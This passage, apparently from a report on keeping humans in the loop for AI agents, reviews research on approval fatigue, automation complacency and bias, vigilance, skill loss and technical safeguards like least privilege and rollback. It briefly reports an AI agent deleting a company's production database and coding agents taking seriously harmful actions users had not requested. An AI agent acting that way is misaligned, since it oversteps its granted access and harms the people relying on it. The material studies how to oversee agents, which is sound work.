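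Responsibility can also shift to people with little control over the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work.

Green does not want algorithms to run without people. Green's alternative, institutional oversight, would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could use the algorithm. A software company could borrow part of this by measuring what its approvers catch before counting them as a safeguard.

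The evidence applies only partly to outages. A judge may never learn whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime, whereas an engineer often knows within minutes whether a restart worked. Engineers may therefore get better at judging an agent's routine proposals, but they get far less practice with rare, disastrous ones. Green's warning applies most clearly to a company that considers an agent too unreliable to run alone but gives it full access to production because somebody clicks "approve".

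### Technical safeguards instead of approval

The opposing case is that the company should make mistakes impossible or easy to undo, so that it matters less whether anybody notices them. One method is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. PocketOS's agent could not have deleted the database if its token had covered only web domains. *Parallax* (2026) proposes another method, which is to save a copy of the system's state before any destructive step so that software can restore it. Unlike a human reviewer, these measures do not become less effective late at night or after many requests.

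Companies can use people more selectively by requiring their approval only for actions that can't be undone. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that can take only reversible actions by itself, such as quarantining an email or cutting off a login session. Wiping data or destroying a credential requires a person's approval. The agent must also write an undo script for each action it proposes, and an analyst can run that script with one click.

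Automatic checks may prevent harm that human approvers let through. Anthropic examined real coding sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weak evidence, because users often chose their own mode and may have been doing different work, and a language model graded the sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

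Technical safeguards also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated area, as safe but hard to maintain because engineers have to configure each new capability. People under pressure may give an agent broad access to get the work done. Backups can be lost along with the data they protect, as happened at PocketOS.

A rollback cannot undo everything either. It can restore a database but cannot bring back customers who gave up during the outage. *Parallax* acknowledges that nobody can reliably reverse a sent email or a request to another company's service, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions like these. Limiting an agent's permissions also does not help much when its task requires a dangerous permission, as when its job is to delete old customer records.

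For most actions, technical safeguards should come first because they don't depend on anyone's attention. Human approval is most useful for harm that these safeguards don't prevent, where a person may know something the software does not.

### Reasons that do not depend on catching errors

There may be good reason for a person to decide even if an agent would make fewer mistakes. At 2:47 a.m., Helen chose to lose some sales from an empty homepage so that the next day's parcels would leave on time. An agent might have predicted the losses from each option more accurately, but the company would still have had to decide which loss it preferred. Ghanem makes a similar point about specifications, the written statements of what a system should do. Automatic checks can show whether software meets its specification, but the people the system is for should decide whether the specification is right.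 This argument is about legitimacy, meaning who is entitled to decide, and doesn't assume that those people decide well.

Keeping a person in the loop rarely requires them to approve every action. Helen's company could decide in advance that parcels matter more than recommendations and let an agent act on that. Helen would need to decide herself only when an unforeseen conflict arose or the choice was too important to delegate.

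Another reason is accountability, since current rules hold people and organisations responsible for an AI system's risks. Somebody who expects to answer for a deployment also has a reason to be careful beforehand. But Ghanem places this responsibility mainly with an owner who sets the policy, accepts the remaining risk and answers even for actions that no person approved. Making a tired approver answer for a system somebody else designed would repeat what Green criticises in Detroit.

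People also learn from working with agents and from seeing them fail. Mitchell and colleagues argue that failures are a normal part of acting in the human world and give people chances to learn and improvise. But an engineer learns almost nothing by approving a restart without reading the evidence, and may learn a lot by studying that restart the next day. Learning is therefore a reason to investigate some of an agent's work, and this can be done afterwards.

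### Which actions need approval

The argument for a human in the loop holds best when an action could do serious or irreversible harm, there is time for a proper review, and the reviewer knows something that the automatic checks do not. Ghanem's criteria lead to a similar place, reserving approval of individual actions for those that are severe or hard to undo and can wait for an informed decision. Applied to work in production, this gives roughly the following:

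| Agent's action | Should a person approve it each time? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | No | Mistakes rarely do harm, and there are far too many requests |
| Restarting one of many servers | No | Automatic checks cost less, and the harm is small |
| Temporarily blocking an attacker's traffic | No | Delay helps the attacker, and the block can expire by itself |
| Turning off part of a shop during a sale | Yes, unless the company has already set priorities | Somebody has to choose which loss to accept |
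| Changing the code that checks passwords | Yes | Tests may miss a serious flaw, and the change can usually wait |
| Emailing every customer | Yes | Nobody can take the message back |
| Deleting production data | Yes, with a tested backup as well | The loss may be permanent, and the deletion can usually wait |

Some developers already keep a person in the loop for risky actions. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of loops, which are specifications for agents that keep working without step-by-step instructions. Of these loops, 36% included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive or financial, or that affected production or anything outside the system.

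The hardest case is an irreversible action that cannot wait, because approval would come too late and a rollback would not help. Ghanem would not let the agent take such an action. This rule will sometimes allow damage that a fast agent could have prevented, but without it, an agent could do permanent harm before anyone can object.

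## Automation complacency and automation bias

People who can catch an agent's mistakes may still stop looking for them. Suppose the London shop lets its agent propose restarts, and the last 60 proposals were all sensible. Ruth used to open the logs before approving a restart, but now she approves it after reading only the agent's summary.

Ruth may be showing automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, typically after it has worked well. Complacency does no harm until the system makes a mistake. A person may then show automation bias by following the system's wrong advice, or by missing a problem because the system raised no alarm. Researchers call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. If the agent proposes restarting the wrong server and Ruth agrees, she makes an error of commission. If it reports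 that checkout is healthy and she goes back to sleep while customers' payments fail, she makes an error of omission.

Complacency is not the only reason people miss mistakes. If Ruth approves a harmful restart without opening the logs, any of these could explain it:

| Explanation | What is going on |
|---|---|
| Justified trust | Ruth checks as often as the agent's errors and their likely cost warrant, and this error fell between two checks |
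| Automation complacency | The agent's good record has led her to check less often than that |
| Approval fatigue | This is her fiftieth request tonight, and she would approve a colleague's request just as carelessly |
| Lack of sleep | She would miss the problem on any screen, whoever had proposed the restart |
| Vigilance decrement | She has spent an hour watching for rare faults, and people detect fewer of them as time passes, with or without automation |

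The approval log would be identical in every case, so a company cannot tell from the log alone which problem it has.

### Watching for something rare

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well people stay attentive during long watches. In his clock test, published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps, and had to respond whenever it jumped two steps at once. After the first half-hour, they detected about 10% fewer double jumps, and their performance then declined more slowly.

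Mackworth could reduce or even remove the decline in vigilance by giving people a half-hour break, interrupting them with a telephone call or telling them how well they were doing, according to a review, *The vigilance decrement* (2025). Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, so a message reminding approvers to be careful may be a poor choice for a company's main safeguard.

People can detect less for different reasons, and psychologists have used signal detection theory since the early 1960s to separate two of them. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell a real signal from a harmless event. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a signal. In the standard version of the theory:

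d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose a reviewer starts the evening by refusing 84% of harmful requests and, by mistake, 16% of sound ones. An hour later, the reviewer refuses only half of the harmful ones. The mistaken refusals indicate why:

| | Harmful requests refused | Sound requests refused | d′ |
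|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Later, if the reviewer has become more reluctant to refuse | 50% | 2% | 2 |
| Later, if the reviewer has become worse at telling them apart | 50% | 16% | 1 |

Researchers have argued for about 60 years over whether people become more reluctant to report events during a long watch or less sensitive to them. Some early investigators thought that people mostly become more reluctant when events come slowly, and that sensitivity falls more when events come fast. More recent work has challenged the evidence that sensitivity falls at all. Part of the difficulty is that people may stop paying attention. Someone who daydreams for five minutes makes no correct reports and no false alarms, and in the totals that is hard to distinguish from a mixture of reluctance and poor sensitivity.

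*The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. These target rows made up between 2% and 36% of the total. People found a smaller share of the targets when targets were rare. Over time, they also became slightly more reluctant to report a target, especially when targets were rare, although their ability to tell targets from other rows held steady. Better AI agents make fewer bad requests, so the people supervising them may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

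### When software is already watching

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured what people missed when they had automation to rely on, which Mackworth's subjects did not. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they had to notice any malfunction it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people, either 87.5% or 56.25%, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for the others.

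After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. Some people in the constant group had a version that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, which suggests that consistent automation can make people less vigilant even when it performs poorly.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on competing work. An engineer who is nominally on the loop but also writes code and answers questions from customer support has a lot of competing work.

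The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft while watching gauges. Half of them also had a computerised aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong. On six occasions the aid failed to announce that a gauge needed attention. Students with the aid responded to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it about 65% of the time. These figures cover only the occasions when the aid failed, so they do not show whether people would be better off without one.

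Professional pilots made similar errors. In a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, nearly all of the 25 airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the engine's other readings were normal. About two-thirds of the pilots later remembered at least one further sign of fire that had never appeared. An engineer who sincerely remembers checking the graphs before approving a fix may also be wrong, so logs of which graphs the engineer opened are better evidence for a postmortem.

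Adding a second person did not reduce these errors when Skitka and colleagues tested pairs in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000). Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss what the automation had not flagged, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. If two people each missed 41% of the unannounced events independently, both would miss only 17% (0.41 × 0.41). Crew members may therefore have tended to miss the same events, or each may have left some of the checking to the other.

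### Why experience is not enough protection

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias largely come from the same process. People have limited attention, so they shift it from whatever seems under control to whatever needs them. How much they shift depends on the system's past reliability and consistency, their individual traits and their workload. Some people stop looking at the original readings, while others look at them without taking them in because the automation has already supplied an answer.

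Each time Ruth skips the logs and nothing goes wrong, skipping them seems a little more reasonable. A failure would interrupt this pattern, but a reliable agent could go months without one.

This account explains why experts make these errors too. Expertise helps people interpret a reading only if they pay attention to it. Experts have often seen a system work correctly many more times than beginners have, and they usually have more other tasks to do. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias among experienced people as well as novices, and concluded that ordinary practice does not eliminate either.

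Experience still helps. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

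| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the software's suggestions were correct. A hospital that measured their performance only under those conditions would not have learned how much their experience helped when the software was wrong.

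### Doctors and language models

Language models may make the problem worse, because fluent, confident prose can make weak reasoning seem stronger than it is. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Two trials in Pakistan did examine how wrong advice from a language model affects doctors.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues set out the plan for the first trial in *Trust or Verify* (2025) and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could see unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could see recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. Nobody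 had to use ChatGPT, but about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps. Participating doctors who received sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received partly flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice.

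The gap between the two groups' averages probably understates the effect of flawed advice, since half of the second group's advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the unadjusted gap on those with flawed advice was about 23 points.

But automation bias may not account for the whole gap. Every doctor in the trial had AI advice, so the trial compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. A doctor who recognized a wrong suggestion and then worked alone could still have scored lower than a colleague who was shown the right answer. The trial shows that doctors do worse when the AI is wrong, but not how many would have done better without its advice.

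*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the second trial, which tested a way to make doctors look harder at the advice most likely to be wrong. All 72 doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also received a nudge, a prompt that steers people without forcing them. It showed them ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and gave each case's recommendation an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families.

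Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the real benefit could be substantial or too small to matter much. The result is encouraging because the doctors kept the AI's help and the prompt took little of their time. However, the light is itself an automated judgement. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green, and a doctor who has learned to rely on it might check less carefully than one who never had it. Somarouthu's team at Amazon takes the same risk when it compares answers from three companies' models.

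Doctors may rely on AI less when they treat real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors had help from a chatbot called PreA. If those doctors had adopted its assessments wholesale, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it. But a program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against mindless copying, but much weaker evidence that doctors would catch a mistake, because the researchers did not plant wrong assessments. The comparison also could not detect doctors who accepted an assessment identical to what they would have written anyway.

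### Code that looks fine

People can also check an agent's work and still miss the mistake. The participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 39% of the hidden defects in an agent's code, but they rarely accepted the code without any checks of their own. The researchers followed each of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect to see where the checking went wrong:

| What the participant did | Number of tasks |
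|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these steps. The largest drop-off came at the second step, when people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a gym member's total charges, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

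In other tasks, the agent's code failed the automatic tests and a comment explained why. Participants readily noticed these defects, which is unsurprising because they could not submit their work until the tests passed. The contrast mostly shows how much people depend on alerts to find defects.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had produced one correct piece of code in between. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's idea that complacency is interrupted by failures and builds again with successes, but the 11 cases came from only six people.

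After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how they had done. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks became better targeted but no more frequent. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. People who often gave multi-step work to AI agents were no better at finding defects than people who rarely did.

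Participants spent 62% of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, presumably because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. A company that judged approvers' attention by keystrokes might therefore rate its best reviewers as idle. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish good checking from bad.

These studies each covered a single session. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, looked for habituation over months, using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents between January and July 2025, for 11,429 reviews in total. On average, reviewers approved 30.5% of the time in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell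 for 28%. Among people with at least 20 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.8% in the last.

Yu and colleagues tested whether reviewers' comments became vaguer, as they should have if the reviewers were getting lazy. They measured variety of vocabulary, the amount of information in the wording, references to particular pieces of code, and whether a comment requested action. None of the four measures declined steadily. Individual reviewers' comments changed in style, but in different directions. Changes in approval tended to come before changes in how often comments mentioned specific code, so a company that watched comments for early signs of carelessness would probably notice too late.

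It is therefore unclear whether these reviewers became complacent. Yu and colleagues had no data on how many defects got through, and they cannot rule out that the agents' code improved. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence against improvement in the code as the explanation, but experience and date increase together and are hard to separate. Approvals of code written by people showed no similar trend, so reviewers were not becoming lenient about everything. They may have learned which jobs to give an agent. Even at the end they approved less than half the time, so they were not approving everything automatically.

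### Is complacency just a label for mistakes?

Some researchers think that "complacency" explains nothing. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that the word replaces one label with another. For example, an investigator might say that a pilot missed a reading because of complacency, when the only evidence of complacency is the missed reading. Such an explanation cannot be disproved for any accident, and it leaves out what the pilot was attending to and why.

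Neville Moray argued that a missed fault does not prove that the operator was complacent. Nobody can watch everything at once, so even an ideal operator will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. In Moray's view, complacency means looking less often than the best possible strategy requires.

The restarts at the London shop illustrate this. In the earlier calculation, reviewing a restart cost more than it saved, so Ruth would be right not to review them, even though she would miss every harmful restart the agent proposed. Her policy would still be correct after one of them caused an outage, although an investigator who found that she had approved dozens without opening the logs might call her complacent.

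The same applies to how readily a reviewer should refuse. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, R the cost of wrongly refusing a sound request, and M the cost of approving a harmful one. To keep the total cost as low as possible, the reviewer should refuse a request when:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (R ÷ M)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the request were harmful than if it were sound. As the agent improves, p falls and the reviewer should demand stronger evidence before refusing. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2, and suppose that approving a harmful request costs 19 times as much as refusing a sound one. For every 10,000 requests, the best policy gives approximately:

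| Agent | Harmful requests | Share the reviewer catches | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 requests is harmful | 500 | 84% | 79 | 1,507 |
| 1 in 200 requests is harmful | 50 | 43% | 28 | 148 |

The reviewer is just as able and conscientious with the better agent, but catches a much smaller share of its harmful requests. The company is still better off, because fewer harmful requests get through and the reviewer blocks far fewer sound ones. So neither a falling detection rate nor a rising approval rate like the one on GitHub proves complacency.

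Dekker and Hollnagel's objection works well against accident reports but less well against experiments. In Skitka's experiment, all the students had the same gauges, and the researchers knew in advance when the aid would fail. Students with the aid noticed far fewer of the events it missed than students without it, and that finding doesn't depend on hindsight. Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that people would miss more failures when using automation with steady reliability, and their results could have contradicted that prediction.

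Moray's objection is harder to answer with those experiments, because people may have sensibly neglected the gauges to concentrate on steering. Later researchers addressed it by measuring how thoroughly people checked the automation. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave people an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. They worked out beforehand which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis, then counted how many of those the person opened. People tended to open too few, which the researchers could detect even when the diagnosis was correct and no harm followed.

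That standard seems right for outages too. It is reasonable to predict that a group of approvers will check less after months of good advice, but much less reasonable to explain one engineer's mistake afterwards as complacency. The engineer at Amazon who followed the outdated wiki advice did act on wrong advice, but whether that was complacency depends on how often the tool had been wrong before and how long a check would have taken, and Amazon has published neither. A company should call a responder complacent only if it had specified before the outage how much checking the job required.

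### From clinics and coding tasks to outages

None of these experiments tested how on-call engineers respond to an AI agent's wrong diagnosis during a real outage. The percentages probably do not carry over to that setting, but the general tendency probably does, since it has appeared among students, pilots, radiologists and programmers, with automation as simple as a gauge alarm and as complicated as a language model.

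One reason is that the AI was wrong so often. The doctors in Pakistan received bad advice in half of their cases, and the radiologists in 12 of the last 40. An agent that a company trusts with restarts should be wrong much less often. People who see an obvious error early in an experiment have reason to look for others, whereas Ruth may see hundreds of good proposals before a bad one. If detection falls as errors become rarer, as it did in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment, she might catch a smaller share of the errors than the doctors did.

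Outages also provide more feedback than written diagnostic cases. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than real-time consultations. A written case stays the same whatever the doctor decides. If Ruth approves a useless restart, the graphs will usually show within minutes that customers still cannot pay. She can then reconsider, much as Dissanayake's participants did after a visible failure. Automation bias should therefore do less harm in an outage when the action is reversible and its effect is easy to see. Feedback comes too late if she has approved deleting a database, and it can mislead her if the graph is broken, as it was at 2:16 a.m.

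Higher stakes may make engineers more careful. One of Dissanayake's participants admitted putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. But people the researchers interviewed beforehand said they checked less when they were in a hurry. An outage is both important and urgent, and these studies do not show which affects checking more.

The older laboratory work applies to some jobs better than others. The clock test is more like the job of someone who watches an agent's actions for a whole shift in case one needs stopping than like Ruth's night, since she is asleep until a page arrives. The 1993 flight experiment is closer to work during an outage, because responders have to monitor the agent while they answer customer support, talk to colleagues and work on the fault themselves.

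A second person may help more in incident response than the finding about crews suggests. Skitka's pairs sat together and shared the same displays and aid. Helen joined Ruth later and had not spent half an hour blaming the payment company, so it was easier for her to question that explanation. If Helen had only read the agent's brief and agreed with it, she would have been more like the second member of one of those crews.

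The other large difference is that most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, while engineers may work with the same agent for years. Even the GitHub records cover only seven months. A doctor who followed bad advice for 75 minutes could still diagnose patients without it the next morning, but an engineer who has let an agent diagnose problems for two years may have lost some of the skill needed to notice when it is wrong.

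## How automation weakens awareness and skill

Control room operators were losing skills decades before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants where automatic controllers had taken over work people once did by hand.

A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving people the tasks the designer did not know how to automate. Operators still have to notice when the automation goes wrong, find out why and take control.

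Operators of automated plants take control only when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than an ordinary shift used to demand, but they have spent their shifts watching. Bainbridge gives the example of moving a plant's output to a new level. An experienced operator does this smoothly in a few steps, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After years of watching, an experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. This also makes diagnosis harder, because the operator can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy control.

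Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. In 1983, some people were already concerned that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. The London shop could end up in a similar position. Ruth learned to diagnose outages before the shop had an agent, but a colleague who joins next year may not get the chance.

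Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the most spending on training. The danger from lost skill is greatest when an agent handles nearly everything and leaves operators a few incidents it cannot solve. Operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice, and if an agent never failed, they would not need the skill.

Some operators seem to have reached this conclusion themselves. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

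### Losing track and losing skill

People can take over badly because they don't know what is happening or because they don't know how to do the job. When Tomasz logged on at 2:38 a.m., he understood the checkout code but had missed the first half-hour of the outage. A short briefing could tell him what he had missed. Suppose instead that Ruth has followed an outage from the first alert but has not diagnosed one herself for two years. A briefing would not help her much, because she already knows what has happened.

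Researchers call the difficulty of taking over from automation the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, attributed it partly to lost skill and partly to lost situation awareness, which is knowing a system's state, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. They had people do a navigation task using an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from specialists' rules, and then made the program fail. Poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness most likely fell because people using the automation processed information passively instead of working with it.

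Bainbridge observed that awareness takes time to build, and that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An engineer woken by a page doesn't have that time. An agent's brief supplies many of the facts quickly, but reading it is a fairly passive way to learn them.

It is less clear how much of the work people need to keep. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people recovered worse from a failure when the automation had been carrying out actions for them, but automating the choice between options was associated with better situation awareness. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few studies had systematically compared degrees of automation, with mixed results. An agent that suggests a fix and leaves the engineer to apply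 it may keep people better prepared to handle a failure than one that applies the fix itself, but the research is too limited to be sure.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots for lost skill in a simulator, taking away different parts of the automation. The pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, could still steer well by hand. As they neared the airport, before the final approach, they flew without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to steer, and strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying that way.

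The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning a landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. In another test, the researchers made every airspeed reading wrong and disabled the system that would normally report the fault. All but one of the pilots eventually diagnosed the problem, but only one kept the plane fast enough to avoid setting off the stall warning. Half the pilots set it off at least four times.

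In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues found the same split in people who trained as pilots and then stopped flying for four months. This is worrying for on-call engineers, whose work during an outage is nearly all thinking. Ruth is unlikely to forget how to type a restart command, but she could well get worse at deciding whether to use it.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds wandered from the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying and 7% when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Perhaps pilots lose skill when they stop following what the automation does, but some pilots may concentrate less than others whatever they are doing. The study had no comparison group and had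 not tested the same pilots earlier, so it cannot show that automation made them worse.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The official account is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. At 2:10 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected.

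The readings came back within about a minute. By then, the copilot at the controls had pulled the nose up sharply, and the plane was climbing from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and losing speed. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall, but the copilot mostly kept it raised, and the plane hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

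The copilots did not know what the plane was doing. They noticed within about ten seconds that the speeds were wrong. The computers had detected this too, but displayed only messages about its consequences. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The warning was also misleading because it stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, as it did when the stall became severe. When one of the copilots later correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Ruth's graph of failed payments was misleading in a similar way.

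The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The plane was close to the altitude at which he had left it but was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. Although he had almost 11,000 hours of experience, he had missed everything that led up to this, and the copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything. The BEA judged that it was very difficult for him to diagnose the problem in those conditions.

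The copilots had also never trained in flight to handle the plane by hand at high altitude, where it has much less margin before it stalls. They could not learn this on ordinary flights, because the autopilot normally flies the cruise. Their stall exercises in the simulator took place at low altitude, with a warning they expected and a response they had prepared. Because they had never learned to handle a stall at 35,000 feet, they were closer to the later generation of operators in Bainbridge's argument than to a skilled operator who has become rusty.

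The evidence that passive monitoring was to blame for the accident is weaker. In the minutes before the autopilot disconnected, the copilots discussed the weather, warned the cabin crew about turbulence and changed course. BEA also studied other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise. They often regarded the stall warning as irrelevant, and none used the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, but they survived. Lack of practice helps explain why the Air France crew was vulnerable, but not why they crashed when the other crews didn't.

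### Evidence from medicine and programming

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, which are bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had started using AI to point out possible growths. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and in 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

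This study rightly measured how well people do without the aid after getting used to it. But *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that an observational study like this cannot separate lost skill from changes in the doctors' effort, the patients or other conditions. Even if AI did cause the fall, doctors may have lost the habit of searching thoroughly rather than the ability to recognise an adenoma, and that habit might come back after a few days without AI.

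People who learn a job with AI may never acquire some of its skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had used the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on debugging questions. People who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

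Shen and Tamkin assigned people at random, so their result is better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study's. But their study covered a single short session, so it doesn't show how quickly an experienced engineer loses skill. It is more relevant to the shop's next recruit than to Ruth. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who rely on agents from the start may never develop the expertise they would need to step in.

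### Why a better checker can leave people weaker

A company may let its people's skills decline for good reasons. Gan and Gan show this with a mathematical model of an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors. The skill they model is "verification capacity", people's ability to detect a specified error without the checker.

In the model, evidence about an error comes from basic tests that need no special expertise, from people's skill and from the checker. Each adds to the square of d′, the measure of how well a reviewer can tell errors from sound work:

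d′² = baseline + skill + checker

Gan and Gan assume that reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound work. The share of errors they detect is then:

detection = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Here Φ turns a distance from the middle of a bell curve back into a percentage, and 1.645 is the distance for a 5% false alarm rate.

For example, a company with a baseline of 0.25 and a skill of 0.48 would detect 53% of errors with a weak checker that contributes 2.25, and one more unit of skill would raise that to 64%. With a strong checker that contributes 16, it would detect 99.3%, and the extra unit would raise that only to 99.5%. Practice takes the same time in both cases, so the company has much less reason to spend time on it once it has the strong checker.

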